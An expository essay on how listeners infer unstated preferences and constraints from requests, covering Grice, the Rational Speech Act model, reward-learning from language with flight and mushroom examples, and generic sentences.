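# Why people state goals indirectly, and how listeners infer the preferences and constraints left unsaid

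## What a request tells a listener beyond its words

People who ask for something usually say only part of what they want, and listeners infer the rest. Linguists have studied how listeners do this since the 1960s, in the field of pragmatics, which covers what speakers convey beyond the conventional meaning of their sentences. Psychologists have since taken up the question, and computer scientists now study it because people make requests of software as well as of each other.

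In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) give the example of a traveller who looks over a list of flights and tells a booking agent, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." Suppose that flight is also the expensive one. "The expensive flight" would have got her the same ticket today, but her choice to mention the airline and not the price hints at what matters to her. From the flight alone, the agent might guess that she likes expensive JetBlue flights. Her wording points more towards a preference for JetBlue and leaves open how she feels about price. She may well prefer cheap flights, all else equal, and have accepted the fare to fly with JetBlue.

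The wording of a request is only weak evidence of what the speaker prefers in general. Lin and colleagues point out that someone who asks for "the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue in general, or may just want a cheap flight and be using the airline's name to identify it. Listeners will make mistakes if they infer a lasting preference from every word or never infer one at all.

### Two senses of "indirect"

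The traveller revealed her preference indirectly, by asking for one particular thing. Linguists more often use "indirect" for a request made through a sentence that literally means something else, such as "It's cold in here" from a guest who wants the heating on. *Indirectness* (Ruytenbeek, 2024) traces the standard account to the philosopher John Searle, who held that such a speaker performs two acts at once, the literal one and, through it, the request. "Can you shut the door?" is literally a question about the listener's abilities. The listener sees that nobody is interested in the answer and concludes that the speaker wants the door shut.

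*Individual Differences in Mentalizing Capacity Predict Indirect Request Comprehension* (Trott and Bergen, 2018) cites a 1981 study by Gibbs in which over 80% of the requests that participants produced were indirect in some way. Many indirect requests follow a set pattern ("Could you…", "Would you mind…") and name the action, so listeners understand them easily. "It's cold in here" is harder, because nothing in its form marks it as a request or specifies what to do. The listener has to consider what remedies for cold exist, whether there is a heater or a blanket at hand, who is the host and who the guest, and what the speaker knows. Trott and Bergen observe that a speaker who knows the heater is broken probably isn't asking the listener to turn it on.

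Both senses require inference, but about different things. With the cold room, the listener has to work out what to do now. With the flight, he knows what to do now but not what the traveller would want next time. The causes may differ as well. Politeness and deniability are among the usual explanations for hints about the cold, but they explain little about "I'd like the JetBlue flight", which is a very direct request. Lin and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that people who talk to a booking agent mostly want to get a particular task done, not to describe their preferences in full. A speaker can be indirect in both senses at once, as when she asks whether there is still a seat on the JetBlue flight. Even so, a finding about why people hint that a room is cold does not automatically explain why they name an airline without giving their wider preferences.

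### Grice's cooperative speaker

Nearly all later work builds on an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) treats talk as a cooperative activity, like two people mending a car. If one of them needs four screws, he expects the other to hand him four, not two or six. People in a conversation likewise expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires. Grice called this the cooperative principle and divided it into four groups of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and no more (quantity), avoid saying what they believe false or lack evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner). A listener who assumes the speaker is cooperating can then work out what she must have in mind for her words to make sense. Grice called what she conveys this way an implicature. In his own example,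 someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and hears that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. With the remark about prison, the speaker has said only that the friend has stayed out of it, but she may have implied that he is the sort of person to give in to temptation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* applies the same reasoning to a hearer who takes a question as a request, so the account covers the cold room example. Two of Grice's passing remarks apply to the flight example. Suppose that one man calls Harold Wilson a great man and another, while Wilson is in office, calls the British Prime Minister a great man. Grice left open whether the two have said the same thing, but he thought his maxims could account for any implicature that depended on the choice of one term over the other. A speaker makes the same kind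 of choice between "the JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight". Grice also conceded that he had written the maxims as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information efficiently. He wrote that this was too narrow and that the scheme needed to be broadened to cover talk that aims to influence or direct what other people do.

### The Rational Speech Act model

Grice's maxims can indicate which interpretation a listener will favor, but not how strongly. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) describes the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which quantifies how strongly the listener favors each interpretation. The model replaces the maxims with the single assumption that speakers choose words by their expected effect on a listener. It requires a list of the meanings the speaker might wish to convey, a list of the utterances she could use,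 and the listener's prior beliefs P(m), which are the probabilities he assigns to each meaning m before she speaks. The calculation then has three steps.

It begins with a literal listener, who uses only the conventional meaning of the words. On hearing an utterance u he discards every meaning that would make u false and keeps his prior beliefs about the others:

L₀(m | u) ∝ true(u, m) × P(m)

Here true(u, m) is 1 if u is true when m holds and 0 otherwise. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

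Next comes a speaker who has this literal listener in mind. She favours an utterance the more strongly it would lead him to believe the meaning she intends, less whatever effort it costs her to produce:

S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(α × (ln L₀(m | u) − cost(u)))

The number α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best utterance. At zero she chooses at random, and as α grows she comes closer to always choosing the best one. When α is 1 and all costs are zero, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so she uses each utterance in proportion to how strongly it would make the listener believe what she means.

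Last is the pragmatic listener, who asks what the speaker must mean, given that she chose these words over others. He does so by Bayes' rule, weighting each meaning by how likely she would have been to use these words for it:

L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) × P(m)

Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, works through the steps with the sentence "Alex ate some of the cookies." There are four cookies, and the listener initially gives each possible number eaten, from none to four, a probability of 0.2. The speaker can say that Alex ate all, some or none of them. "Some" is literally true even if Alex ate all four, so a literal listener who hears it gives one, two, three and four a probability of 0.25 each. If the speaker knows that Alex ate all four, "all" would raise the literal listener's probability for four to 1, while "some" would raise it only to 0.25. With α at 1 and no utterance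 costs, she therefore says "all" with probability 0.8 and "some" with probability 0.2. If Alex ate one, two or three, "some" is her only true option, so she says it with probability 1. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore gives a probability of 0.2 / (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2), or about 0.06, to Alex having eaten all four, compared with the literal listener's 0.25. Raising α to 2 lowers this to about 0.02. The model thus makes the familiar reading "some but not all" very likely but not certain, whereas Grice's followers had usually treated it as a conclusion that a listener either draws or does not.

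Prior beliefs can outweigh the effect. If Alex nearly always finishes the plate, the pragmatic listener might start with a prior of 0.96 on all four and 0.01 on each of the other possibilities. The same steps then leave the listener about 94% sure that Alex ate everything, even after hearing "some". Degen cautions that in early experiments people's prior beliefs affected such inferences less than the formula implies. Prior beliefs matter for flight requests too, since nearly every listener starts out believing that people like to pay less.

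*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects that the literal listener doesn't appear in Grice's own reasoning, in which a listener notices that the words alone fall short of what he expected and looks for a meaning that would make up the difference. On this view, a speaker who plans for a hearer who understands only literal meaning would be naive and hardly pragmatic. Degen answers that the literal listener is a device for tying the calculation to dictionary meanings, and that people need not actually listen this way. Goodman and Frank add that without some such starting point, the speaker and listener would reason about each other forever. The answer is reasonable, but if the literal listener is only a device, a good fit between RSA and people's interpretations does not prove that people take these three steps in their heads.

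Goodman and Frank present RSA as a model of what listeners assume about speakers, so it does not require speakers to actually be rational. The assumption of rationality may be optimistic, since real speakers talk under time pressure and often add words they do not need. A listener who thinks a speaker chose her words more carefully than she did will read preferences into accidents of phrasing.

There is good evidence that listeners reason from the options a speaker passed over. Bohn and Frank (2025), in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, ran six online experiments with 231 American adults. A cartoon animal stood between two tables, one holding a single toy and the other holding an identical toy and a different one. The animal turned to the table with two toys and asked for one of them by a made-up name. If it had wanted the toy that was on both tables, it could have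 made that clear by turning to the single-toy table, so it probably wanted the different toy. Participants chose that toy about 80% of the time, and about as often when the animal only looked or pointed without speaking. In a later experiment, they chose it 67% of the time, but this fell to roughly half, which is chance, when a barrier hid the single-toy table from the animal or when the toy on that table appeared only after the animal had turned. Participants seem to have drawn the inference only when the animal could have chosen the other table.

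### Preferences, instructions and limits

The cookie and toy examples involve no lasting preference, and the basic model needs an addition before it can infer one. Suppose the traveller only has to convey which flight she wants today. "The JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" would each make the literal listener certain which one she means, so she has no reason to favour either, and the pragmatic listener learns nothing from her choice between them. Lin and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier RSA work, most of which treated the object or action the speaker has in mind as the only thing worth communicating. The wording becomes informative about her preferences once she also cares what the listener will believe about her tastes, as she might if she expects him to book for her again.

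To write such tastes down, researchers use a reward function, a rule that gives each option a number for how much a person wants it. Usually it is a weighted sum of the option's features:

R(a) = w₁f₁(a) + w₂f₂(a) + …

Each f is 1 if option a has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the weight that the person puts on that feature. Suppose a traveller gives JetBlue a weight of 1 and a high fare a weight of −0.5. An expensive JetBlue flight is worth 0.5 to her and a cheap Delta flight 0, so she takes JetBlue. Another traveller, whose employer pays and who likes the extra legroom that a high fare buys, gives JetBlue 0 and a high fare 0.5. The two flights are worth the same to him as to her, so he also takes JetBlue. Next month the options are a cheap JetBlue flight and an expensive Delta one, and she takes JetBlue while he takes Delta. An agent who had seen only their first bookings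 could not have predicted this difference. It would have helped if she had asked for "the JetBlue flight" and he had asked for "the expensive one", because each request mentions the feature that the traveller values.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, use mushroom picking to illustrate two ways a speaker can convey a reward function. An instruction, such as "pick the spotted red one", names an action. It tells the listener exactly what to do if a spotted red mushroom is available, but gives him no guidance if there is none, and the literal listener in their model then picks at random. A description, such as "blue ones are harmful", states how good or bad a feature is without naming an action. It applies wherever blue mushrooms grow, but may not help the listener choose among the others. Real requests often do some of both. One participant in an experiment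 by Lin and colleagues asked for "one stop that is short", which picks out a flight and also reveals something about how the speaker feels about stopovers. "The JetBlue flight" has the form of an instruction, and the listener has to infer from it which features of a flight the speaker cares about.

A request may carry an unstated constraint, which is a limit on acceptable actions that the speaker doesn't put into words. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle such limits, gives the example of a user at a medical appointment who says "Turn on Do Not Disturb" but may still need calls from emergency contacts to get through. Unlike a traveller's preference for an airline, which can be weighed against a high fare, this need can't be traded for more quiet. Permissions can also have unstated limits. *AM-Bench* (2026), which covers agents working from incomplete instructions,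 advises users to distinguish permission to inspect a report from permission to open the underlying records or change the system they came from. A person who asks a colleague to look over a report would seldom think to add that. The listener has to infer these limits from knowledge of phones, hospitals and offices, because the speaker's words give little indication of them.

There are several kinds of evidence on how well people and machines do this. Formal models show what speakers and listeners would do if they chose and interpreted words for their effects, but not whether people actually do so. Experimenters can test this by assigning each participant a reward function and comparing the listener's guess with it, though the speakers don't really hold the preferences being studied. Dialogues over repeated rounds allow freer wording, which makes the reason behind any one phrase harder to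 isolate. Research on indirect requests addresses why people hint, but it mostly concerns hints like "It's cold in here" and applies to airline names only by analogy. If a program predicts people's choices better after learning from what they say, their wording must have contained usable information, whether or not human listeners extract it in the same way. Tests of AI agents on limits that users never stated measure how well particular systems infer those limits, but don't explain why people leave them unstated.

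## Theory: why a speaker who expects later choices describes preferences

A traveller who will never use the same booking agent again only needs him to get today's ticket right. If he will also book for her next month, she benefits from telling him what she likes. Sumers and colleagues built a formal model in which what a speaker says depends on her horizon, the number of choices she expects the listener to base on one utterance. She does best to name an action when the horizon is short and to say which features are good or bad when it is long.

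### From accurate beliefs to good choices

The basic RSA speaker chooses words to give the listener accurate beliefs, so she has no reason to prefer a useful truth to a useless one. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, give the example of a friend about to step into a busy street. He could learn as much about the world from a remark about a passing cloud as from one about an oncoming car. The speaker in their model mentions the car because she cares what he does next. She still has to change his beliefs, but she values those beliefs for the choices they lead to.

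The usual RSA experiments can't show which kind of speaker people are, because one object is right and the others are all equally wrong, so a listener who understands what the speaker means also picks the right object. Sumers and colleagues simulated such a game, with one object worth 100 points and two worth nothing. Three simulated speakers chose their words in exactly the same way: one who wanted the listener to have accurate beliefs, one who wanted the listener to take the best option, and one who wanted the listener to earn as many points as possible on average.

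The three differed once every option had some value of its own. In this game, objects have six possible features, each worth some number of points, and the speaker can tell the listener what one feature is worth. A speaker who only wants the listener to have accurate beliefs is as likely to tell him that a feature is worth nothing as that another is worth 2 points, because either statement settles one of his six unknowns. The listener averaged 0.54 points per choice with this speaker, and 1.28 with a speaker who cared about his points in every situation he might face and always chose the best message.

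The 2022 model takes over this last kind of speaker and adds the horizon. Each utterance u has a present value, which is the reward the listener can expect from the options in view once he has heard it:

Present(u) = Σ P(listener picks a | u) × R(a)

The sum runs over the options a in view, and R is the reward function. The future value of the utterance is the same quantity averaged over all the sets of options he might meet later. For a horizon of H choices, the speaker blends the two:

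U(H) = [Present + (H − 1) × Future] / H

At H = 1, the speaker considers only the options in view. At H = 4, those options get a quarter of the weight and the unknown later options get three quarters. The speaker chooses each utterance with probability proportional to exp(β × U(H)), where β sets how consistently she chooses the utterance with the highest U(H), as α did in the RSA formula.

*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) presented an earlier version of the model without the division by H. Omitting the division does not change which utterance is best, but it makes a speaker with a long horizon more consistent than one with a short horizon, simply because her totals, and the gaps between them, are larger.

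### A worked example

Suppose a guide is helping a tourist to pick mushrooms. There are nine kinds, one for each combination of three colours and three patterns, and a mushroom is worth the sum of its two features:

| | Spotted (+1) | Solid (0) | Striped (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Green (+2)** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Red (0)** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Blue (−2)** | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Each patch holds three different kinds of mushroom, which makes 84 possible patches. The patch in view holds a spotted red mushroom, a spotted blue one and a solid red one. The guide knows what they are all worth and can make one statement. The tourist will pick one mushroom here and may then go on to other patches without her.

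The tourist starts out thinking that any feature is as likely to be good as bad, so a mushroom he has been told nothing about has an expected value of zero to him. In the model, he picks mushrooms that seem better to him more often than ones that seem worse, but not every time. We can shorten the arithmetic by assuming that he always picks the mushroom that seems best and chooses at random when several tie. Sumers and colleagues do not make this simplification, but it hardly changes the numbers.

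If the speaker says "take the spotted red one", the listener does so and gains 1, which is the instruction's present value. Each patch holds three of the nine kinds of mushroom, so the spotted red one will turn up in a third of later patches, and there he gains 1 again. In the other two thirds, the instruction doesn't help and he picks at random from the remaining eight kinds, which are worth −1 in total, or −0.125 on average. The instruction's future value is therefore 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−0.125) = 0.25.

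If the guide instead says that blue is worth −2, the listener avoids the spotted blue mushroom but can't choose between the two red ones. He gains 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, so the present value is 0.5. In later patches he avoids blue wherever he can. The six kinds that are not blue are worth 6 in total, or 1 each on average. Only one of the 84 patches is entirely blue, and there he gets −2 on average, so the future value is 83/84 × 1 + 1/84 × (−2) = 0.964.

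"Green is +2" doesn't help the listener choose here, because no green mushroom is in view. He picks at random among mushrooms worth 1, −1 and 0, so the statement's present value is 0. But in 64 of the 84 patches he can pick a green mushroom, worth 2 on average. In the other 20 he picks at random among red and blue ones, which average −1. The future value is therefore 64/84 × 2 + 20/84 × (−1), or about 1.286.

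| Utterance | Present | Future | U(1) | U(2) | U(3) | U(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1 | 0.25 | **1** | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.438 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.5 | 0.964 | 0.5 | **0.732** | 0.810 | 0.848 |
| "Green is +2" | 0 | 1.286 | 0 | 0.643 | **0.857** | **0.964** |

The instruction works best if the tourist is making one choice, the description of blue if he is making two, and the description of green if he is making three or more. No other message available to the guide does better in any of these cases. Sumers and colleagues report the same order for a guide who starts from the spotted red mushroom. As she plans for more choices, she switches to describing blue and then green, even though nothing green is in sight.

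A listener would often misjudge a guide's horizon from a single sentence, because the margins between utterances can be small. With a horizon of two and β at 10, a guide choosing among only these three utterances would describe blue 57% of the time, describe green 23% and give the instruction 20%.

### All the starting patches, and larger ones

The patch in the example suits instructions, because no single feature picks out the spotted red mushroom. Descriptions work better in many other patches. If the choice is between a spotted green mushroom, a solid red one and a striped blue one, "green is +2" leads the tourist to the best one. Sumers and colleagues therefore ran the model from all 84 starting patches, with horizons from one to ten. At a horizon of one, a guide who could only give instructions earned the tourist 1.75 on average, the highest possible result because it is the average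 value of the best mushroom in a patch. A guide who could only give descriptions came close. As the horizon grew, descriptions earned more than instructions, and guides who could use either stopped giving instructions altogether. In the earlier version of the model, this happened at every horizon above two.

Guides who could only give instructions kept favouring the patch in view even at a horizon of ten, because they had little to gain by planning ahead. In the simplified arithmetic, the future value of naming a mushroom is always a quarter of what that mushroom is worth, so even the best instruction for later use, "take the spotted green one", has a future value of only 0.75.

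Instructions become relatively more useful as patches get larger. Sumers and colleagues explain that an instruction can pick out the best mushroom however many there are, while a description may leave several candidates. If all nine kinds are in view, a listener told "green is +2" has to choose among three green mushrooms worth 2 on average, while a listener told to take the spotted green one gets 3.

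Larger patches also favour instructions because the named mushroom turns up again more often, though this depends on there being so few kinds of mushroom. When every patch holds seven of the nine kinds, "take the spotted green one" has a future value of 2.25, compared with 2 for "green is +2", so the instruction is better even in the long run. This reason would not carry over to flights. Next month's list may be as long as today's, but it is very unlikely to contain the same flight at the same fare. A long list still gives the traveller a good reason to name the exact flight she wants today, but it does little to make that name useful to her agent next month.

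### When it pays to exaggerate

A speaker who cares only about results may do better by saying something false. Suppose one of three mushrooms in a patch is spotted. The tourist in the full model, who doesn't always take the mushroom that seems best, picks the spotted one 91% of the time if he hears that spots are worth 1, and more than 99% of the time if he hears that they are worth 2. A guide who only wants him to pick that mushroom does better to say that spots are worth 2, even if they are worth only 1.

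In the 2021 simulations, Sumers and colleagues found that a speaker who chose messages only to help with the options in view told the truth just 36% of the time. Her listener earned 1.28 per choice among those options, compared with 0.54 for the listener of a speaker who aimed for accuracy. In other situations, the first speaker's listener earned 0.52, slightly less than if she had made random true statements. When the first speaker considered all nine options, she told the truth 53% of the time, and her listener's average across situations rose to 0.95. When she also chose the best message every time, she always told the truth.

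A long horizon thus favors honesty, since a falsehood that suits one set of options misleads the listener about the next. But the perfect record in the last case is partly due to the scale. The best message for general use was that green is worth 2, and 2 was the highest number the speaker could give. If she could have said 3, the same reasoning would have led her to exaggerate again, because the higher number would have made her listener choose green slightly more reliably.

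People who played the guide turned to descriptions as the horizon grew, but they rarely exaggerated. *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives the speaker two aims, true beliefs and good choices for the listener. In its experiments, people pursued both aims and balanced them by degrees when they conflicted. This makes the theory more believable but also more flexible, because it now has a weight on truthfulness to estimate as well as a horizon.

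### A mixture of motives

In the mushroom model each mushroom has exactly one name. The guide can choose between naming it and describing a feature, but she can't choose between two names for the same thing, which is what the traveller does when she asks for "the JetBlue flight" and not "the expensive flight". The speaker modelled by Lin and colleagues can. With w for the speaker's weights, the probability that she produces utterance u is:

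S(u | w) = α × P_action(u | w) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | w)

P_action models a speaker who wants the right flight today. She picks the best flight on the list and favours words that would get an agent to book it. P_reward models a speaker who is telling the agent about her preferences, regardless of which flights are on offer. The weight of the first motive relative to the second is α, which Lin and colleagues call the speaker's "nearsightedness". This α is different from the α in the RSA formula.

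Suppose "the JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" would work equally well today, so P_action gives each a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that a traveller who cares about JetBlue and not about price would mention the airline 80% of the time and the price 20% if she were only describing her tastes. With α at 0.5, she says "the JetBlue flight" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. A traveller with the opposite tastes says it with probability 0.35, so a listener can infer something about a traveller's tastes from the phrase she uses. At α = 1, both would say it with probability 0.5, and the listener could not infer their tastes from the phrase.

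α and 1/H both give the weight of the present, but they weight different things. Lin and colleagues use α to average two probabilities, as if the speaker picked one motive at random before each sentence and followed it. Sumers and colleagues use 1/H to average two values before the speaker chooses, so the speaker judges each sentence by both standards together.

The mushroom example shows how much the difference between mixing motives and blending them can matter. A guide who always picks the best utterance for her current motive gives the instruction when she cares only about the patch in view and describes green when she cares only about later patches. Under a mixture with α at 0.5, she therefore does each half the time and never mentions blue. Under a blended value with a horizon of two, the guide always describes blue, which is second best by either standard alone but best by the two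 together. If people often compromise this way, a mixture of sharply separate motives will not capture those compromises.

The sentences that Lin and colleagues collected don't settle the matter. Some participants did little more than point at an option ("i like the flight that is $64"), and others described as much of their reward function as they could, which fits a mixture of motives. Many more fell in between, like the participant who asked for "one stop that is short". A mixture can also produce a sentence like this if one of the motives alone would often produce it.

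P_reward is a statistical model that Lin and colleagues trained on sentences from participants whose preferences they knew. It reflects how people talk about their tastes, but it is also not derived from any goal, so it doesn't explain why they talk that way. Letting this part of the speaker model reason about what the listener would come to believe brought no improvement. The horizon model better explains why someone would describe her preferences at all, while the mixture is better at handling the sentences people actually write.

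### Generic sentences

The descriptions in the mushroom model are unnaturally exact. They state, for example, that blue is worth −2, whereas a real guide would tell a tourist that blue mushrooms are harmful. Linguists call such sentences generics and have long puzzled over what makes them true. "Robins lay eggs" sounds right and "robins are female" sounds wrong, though each holds for about half of all robins. "Mosquitos carry malaria" also sounds right, though very few of them do.

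Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, start from prevalence, the chance that a member of the category has the property. They propose that a generic is true when prevalence p is above some threshold, as "most" requires p to be above a half, but that the threshold for a generic is vague. Their listener treats every threshold from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A prevalence of 0.8 clears 80% of these thresholds and a prevalence of 0.1 only 10%, so on hearing the generic he multiplies his prior probability for each prevalence by the prevalence itself:

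L(p | generic) ∝ p × P(p)

His prior P(p) comes from what he knows of comparable categories. For laying eggs, these are other kinds of animals, many of which include no egg-layers.

The speaker considers whether the generic would bring the listener closer to the true prevalence than silence would. Dividing L(p | generic) by P(p) gives p divided by the average prevalence across comparable categories, so she should favour the generic whenever the property is more common in this category than on average. Half of all robins are female, but so are half of most animals, so the ratio is 1 and she is indifferent under the model. If 40% of animal kinds have egg-laying females and the rest have none, the average prevalence of egg-laying is 0.2 and the ratio for robins is 2.5. With the degree of consistency that Tessler and Goodman estimated from their data, she would endorse "robins lay eggs" about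 90% of the time, and 94% of people in their experiment did. She should also favour "mosquitos carry malaria", because malaria is rare among mosquitos but even rarer among other animals.

The model, which uses a vague threshold, accounted for over 99% of the variation in how often people agreed with thirty sentences about animals. A version with one fixed threshold accounted for 93%, so the animal sentences alone give only modest support to a vague threshold. Sentences about people's habits, such as "John runs", separated the two versions much more clearly, with the vague threshold accounting for 89% of the variation and the fixed one for 30%. Three times a year is enough to say that someone climbs mountains, but not that someone runs.

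In one of the experiments on habits, participants read, for example, that John had smoked three times in the past month, and judged whether "John smokes cigarettes" was true. Across 21 such habits, they agreed 85% of the time. Agreement fell to 29% when they also read that something had happened to stop the habit, such as John giving up smoking the day before, even though his past smoking was the same. How often people expected the action in future predicted the answers well, while its past frequency hardly predicted them at all. Tessler and Goodman conclude that such sentences express what the speaker expects to happen. By the same reasoning, a traveller who tells an agent "I fly JetBlue" is describing the flights she expects to choose as well as those she has taken, so the agent can use this to book her next trip.

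This theory does not explain when a speaker will generalise and when she will ask for what she wants now. It assumes that her only alternative to the generic is silence, and that she aims to give the listener accurate beliefs about prevalence, not to help him choose well. The horizon model explains why a speaker would generalise, and Tessler and Goodman give a more realistic account of what a general sentence conveys. Suppose the guide says "spotted ones are tasty", where a tasty mushroom is one worth more than 0. Two of the three spotted kinds are tasty, compared with an average of four in nine across all the colours and patterns, so the guide can properly say this. The tourist should take it to mean that most spotted mushrooms are tasty, but not all. The exception here is the spotted blue one. A listener who treats such a sentence as a rule without exceptions will sometimes do worse than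 the speaker intended.

### What the argument takes for granted

The case for describing preferences depends on how long they last. In the mushroom model, the weights never change. Suppose instead that they have only a probability s of still holding when the tourist reaches a later patch, and that what he has learned is otherwise useless. Every future value then shrinks by the factor s. At a horizon of three, describing green is still best if s is above 0.78. Between 0.78 and 0.35 the guide should describe blue, and below 0.35 she should give the instruction. Unstable tastes thus have the same effect as a shorter horizon. A speaker who expects to deal with the listener for years may still give only an instruction if she doesn't expect to want the same thing next time. Sumers and colleagues add that instructions may also be better when what a person wants depends on what came before. For example,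 no fixed set of weights on dishes can express a preference for variety at dinner.

The model also assumes that speaker and listener mean the same thing by their words. If the tourist had swapped the meanings of "green" and "blue", "green is +2" would lose him 1.286 per later patch instead of gaining it, and he would keep making the mistake after the guide had left. The guide sees what he picks, so she can correct a misunderstood instruction immediately. But "green is +2" doesn't affect his choice in a patch without green, so she wouldn't see the mistake there. With flights, vague words are a more likely problem than swapped ones. One of Lin and colleagues' participants preferred Delta "if affordable", which is useful only to an agent who knows what the speaker can afford. When meanings are uncertain, a speaker has reason to use words whose effect she can check.

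The theory also assumes that the speaker is cooperative. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), which extends the same kind of speaker to explanations, explicitly assumes that she speaks only to be useful to the listener and has no goals of her own. This assumption is nearly harmless when a traveller talks to her own agent, since he is choosing on her behalf and misleading him would hurt her. It is less safe when the agent works for the airline. If she admits that she will pay anything to fly JetBlue, the fare may go up, so she might ask for one flight without revealing her preferences, however many bookings she expects to make.

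A description meant to persuade can have the opposite effect. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) considers speakers who want to persuade the listener and so would offer their strongest evidence. When such a speaker offers only a weak point in favour, the listener may end up less convinced than before, because he infers that she had nothing better. "Spotted ones are quite good" is useful advice from a guide, but it could put a buyer off if it came from someone selling spotted mushrooms. An experiment measured how far this effect depends on what listeners expect of the speaker, and a model that included this reasoning fitted people's judgements better than the alternatives.

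The guide must also know roughly what the listener will face later. In the simulations every patch is equally likely, and the guide knows this. Suppose that no green mushrooms grow where the tourist is going. "Green is +2" is still true, but he has to pick at random among red and blue mushrooms, and he loses 1 per patch on average. If the guide had described blue, he would have lost only 0.1. The best description for general use is therefore best only for a particular range of situations, and a speaker who misjudges that range can give true, well-meant advice that is useless. The traveller runs the same risk if she tells her agent all about airlines and her next trip is to a town that only one airline serves.

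Much of the conflict between present and future arises because the model allows the speaker only one utterance, which Sumers and colleagues list as a limitation. With two sentences, the guide could say "take the spotted red one, and after that look for green", and the tourist would gain 1 now and about 1.29 per patch later. Some of Lin and colleagues' participants did this. One asked for the American flight, then said she needed the cheapest one with fewer stops. The model applies best when the speaker has a reason to avoid a second sentence, such as being in a hurry or not wanting to explain herself, but it has no term for such reasons.

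## Theory: how a listener works back from words to preferences and unstated constraints

A listener who understands how a speaker chooses her words can reason in the other direction, from the words to her preferences. He asks which preferences would have made these words the likely choice, and answers by the pragmatic listener's rule from the RSA model, with the weights w in her reward function in place of meanings:

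L(w | u) ∝ S(u | w) × P(w)

The listener relies on S, his model of the speaker, for everything he infers, so he can understand her words perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusions if he misjudges how she chooses them.

### The JetBlue request

Suppose the traveller wants the only JetBlue flight on the list, which is also the only early one. Her agent thinks she cares about either the airline or the departure time, each with probability 0.5. She would take this flight in both cases, so he can't tell which she cares about from her choice of flight. But she can ask for it as either "the JetBlue flight" or "the early flight".

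Lin and colleagues propose a mixture of motives, with weight α on getting today's flight booked and the remaining weight on describing preferences. Suppose a traveller who only wants the flight booked uses each phrase half the time, and one who is describing her preferences names the feature she cares about 90% of the time. If α is 0.5, a traveller who cares about the airline says "JetBlue" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7, and one who cares about the time says it with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. Hearing "JetBlue" therefore raises the agent's probability that the airline matters from 0.5 to 0.7.

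The listener modelled by Lin and colleagues carries his conclusion from each round into the next. If a second list again has one flight that is both the only JetBlue flight and the only early one, and she again says "JetBlue", he reaches 0.7 × 0.7 / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), or about 0.84. If she says "the early flight" this time, he is back at 0.5. His conclusions depend heavily on α:

| α | After one "JetBlue" | After two |
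|---|---|---|
| 1 (she only wants the flight booked) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| 0 (she only describes her preferences) | 0.9 | 0.99 |

An agent who assumes that α is 1 can still learn her preferences, but only from the flights she picks. Lin and colleagues point out that earlier systems likewise turned the words into an action and then inferred the reward function from the action. If next month's list has a late JetBlue flight and an early Delta one, he will learn what she cares about from her choice, whatever the value of α. Until then, her wording is useful because her choices fit both explanations.

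The rise from 0.7 to 0.84 depends on treating the two requests as separate pieces of evidence, as Lin and colleagues also do. But some travellers may refer to flights by airline out of habit. They would say "JetBlue" every time, and the agent would grow more confident each time without learning anything.

Listeners seem to discount words that a speaker didn't choose for a reason. Someone told to "pick up the tall cup" usually infers that there is a short one nearby. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment in which listeners did not draw this inference when the speaker was said to have an impairment affecting language, and also mislabelled objects and kept giving redundant descriptions. Because the experiment combined these cues, it can't show how much redundancy alone would stop listeners from inferring a contrast from an adjective.

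### What an instruction reveals

The same reasoning can make an instruction useful long after the listener has carried it out. In the mushroom example, a guide looks at a patch with a spotted red mushroom, a spotted blue one and a solid red one, and says "take the spotted red one". A pragmatic listener who assumes she named the best one in view can compare it with the other two. The spotted blue mushroom differs only in colour, so red must be worth more than blue, and the solid red one differs only in pattern, so spots must be worth more than a solid cap. He learns nothing about green or stripes, because no mushroom in the patch had either.

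If he starts out thinking that each feature may be worth anything from −2 to 2, his best estimates are now +1 for red and for spots, −1 for blue and for solid caps, and 0 for the rest. Choosing by these estimates, he gains about 0.76 on average in each later patch, about three times the 0.25 that a literal listener gains from the same instruction. His estimates are still far from perfect, since green is the best colour and he has no reason to look for it. In their simulations, Sumers and colleagues likewise found that pragmatic inference helped most when the speaker had a short horizon and wasn't trying to teach anything general.

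### Why speakers leave constraints out

Preferences show up in what a speaker mentions, but a listener also has to interpret what she leaves out. A simple rule, invented here for illustration, captures why she might say nothing about a constraint that matters to her. Let p be the probability, in her estimate, that the listener will respect it unprompted, L the loss to her if he doesn't, and c the cost of mentioning it. If mentioning it guarantees that he complies, she should do so only when

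(1 − p) × L > c

With L at 100 and c at 1, she leaves out any constraint she thinks is more than 99% safe. This is reasonable if she is right about p, but if p is really 0.6, she saves 1 by leaving the constraint out and loses 40 on average.

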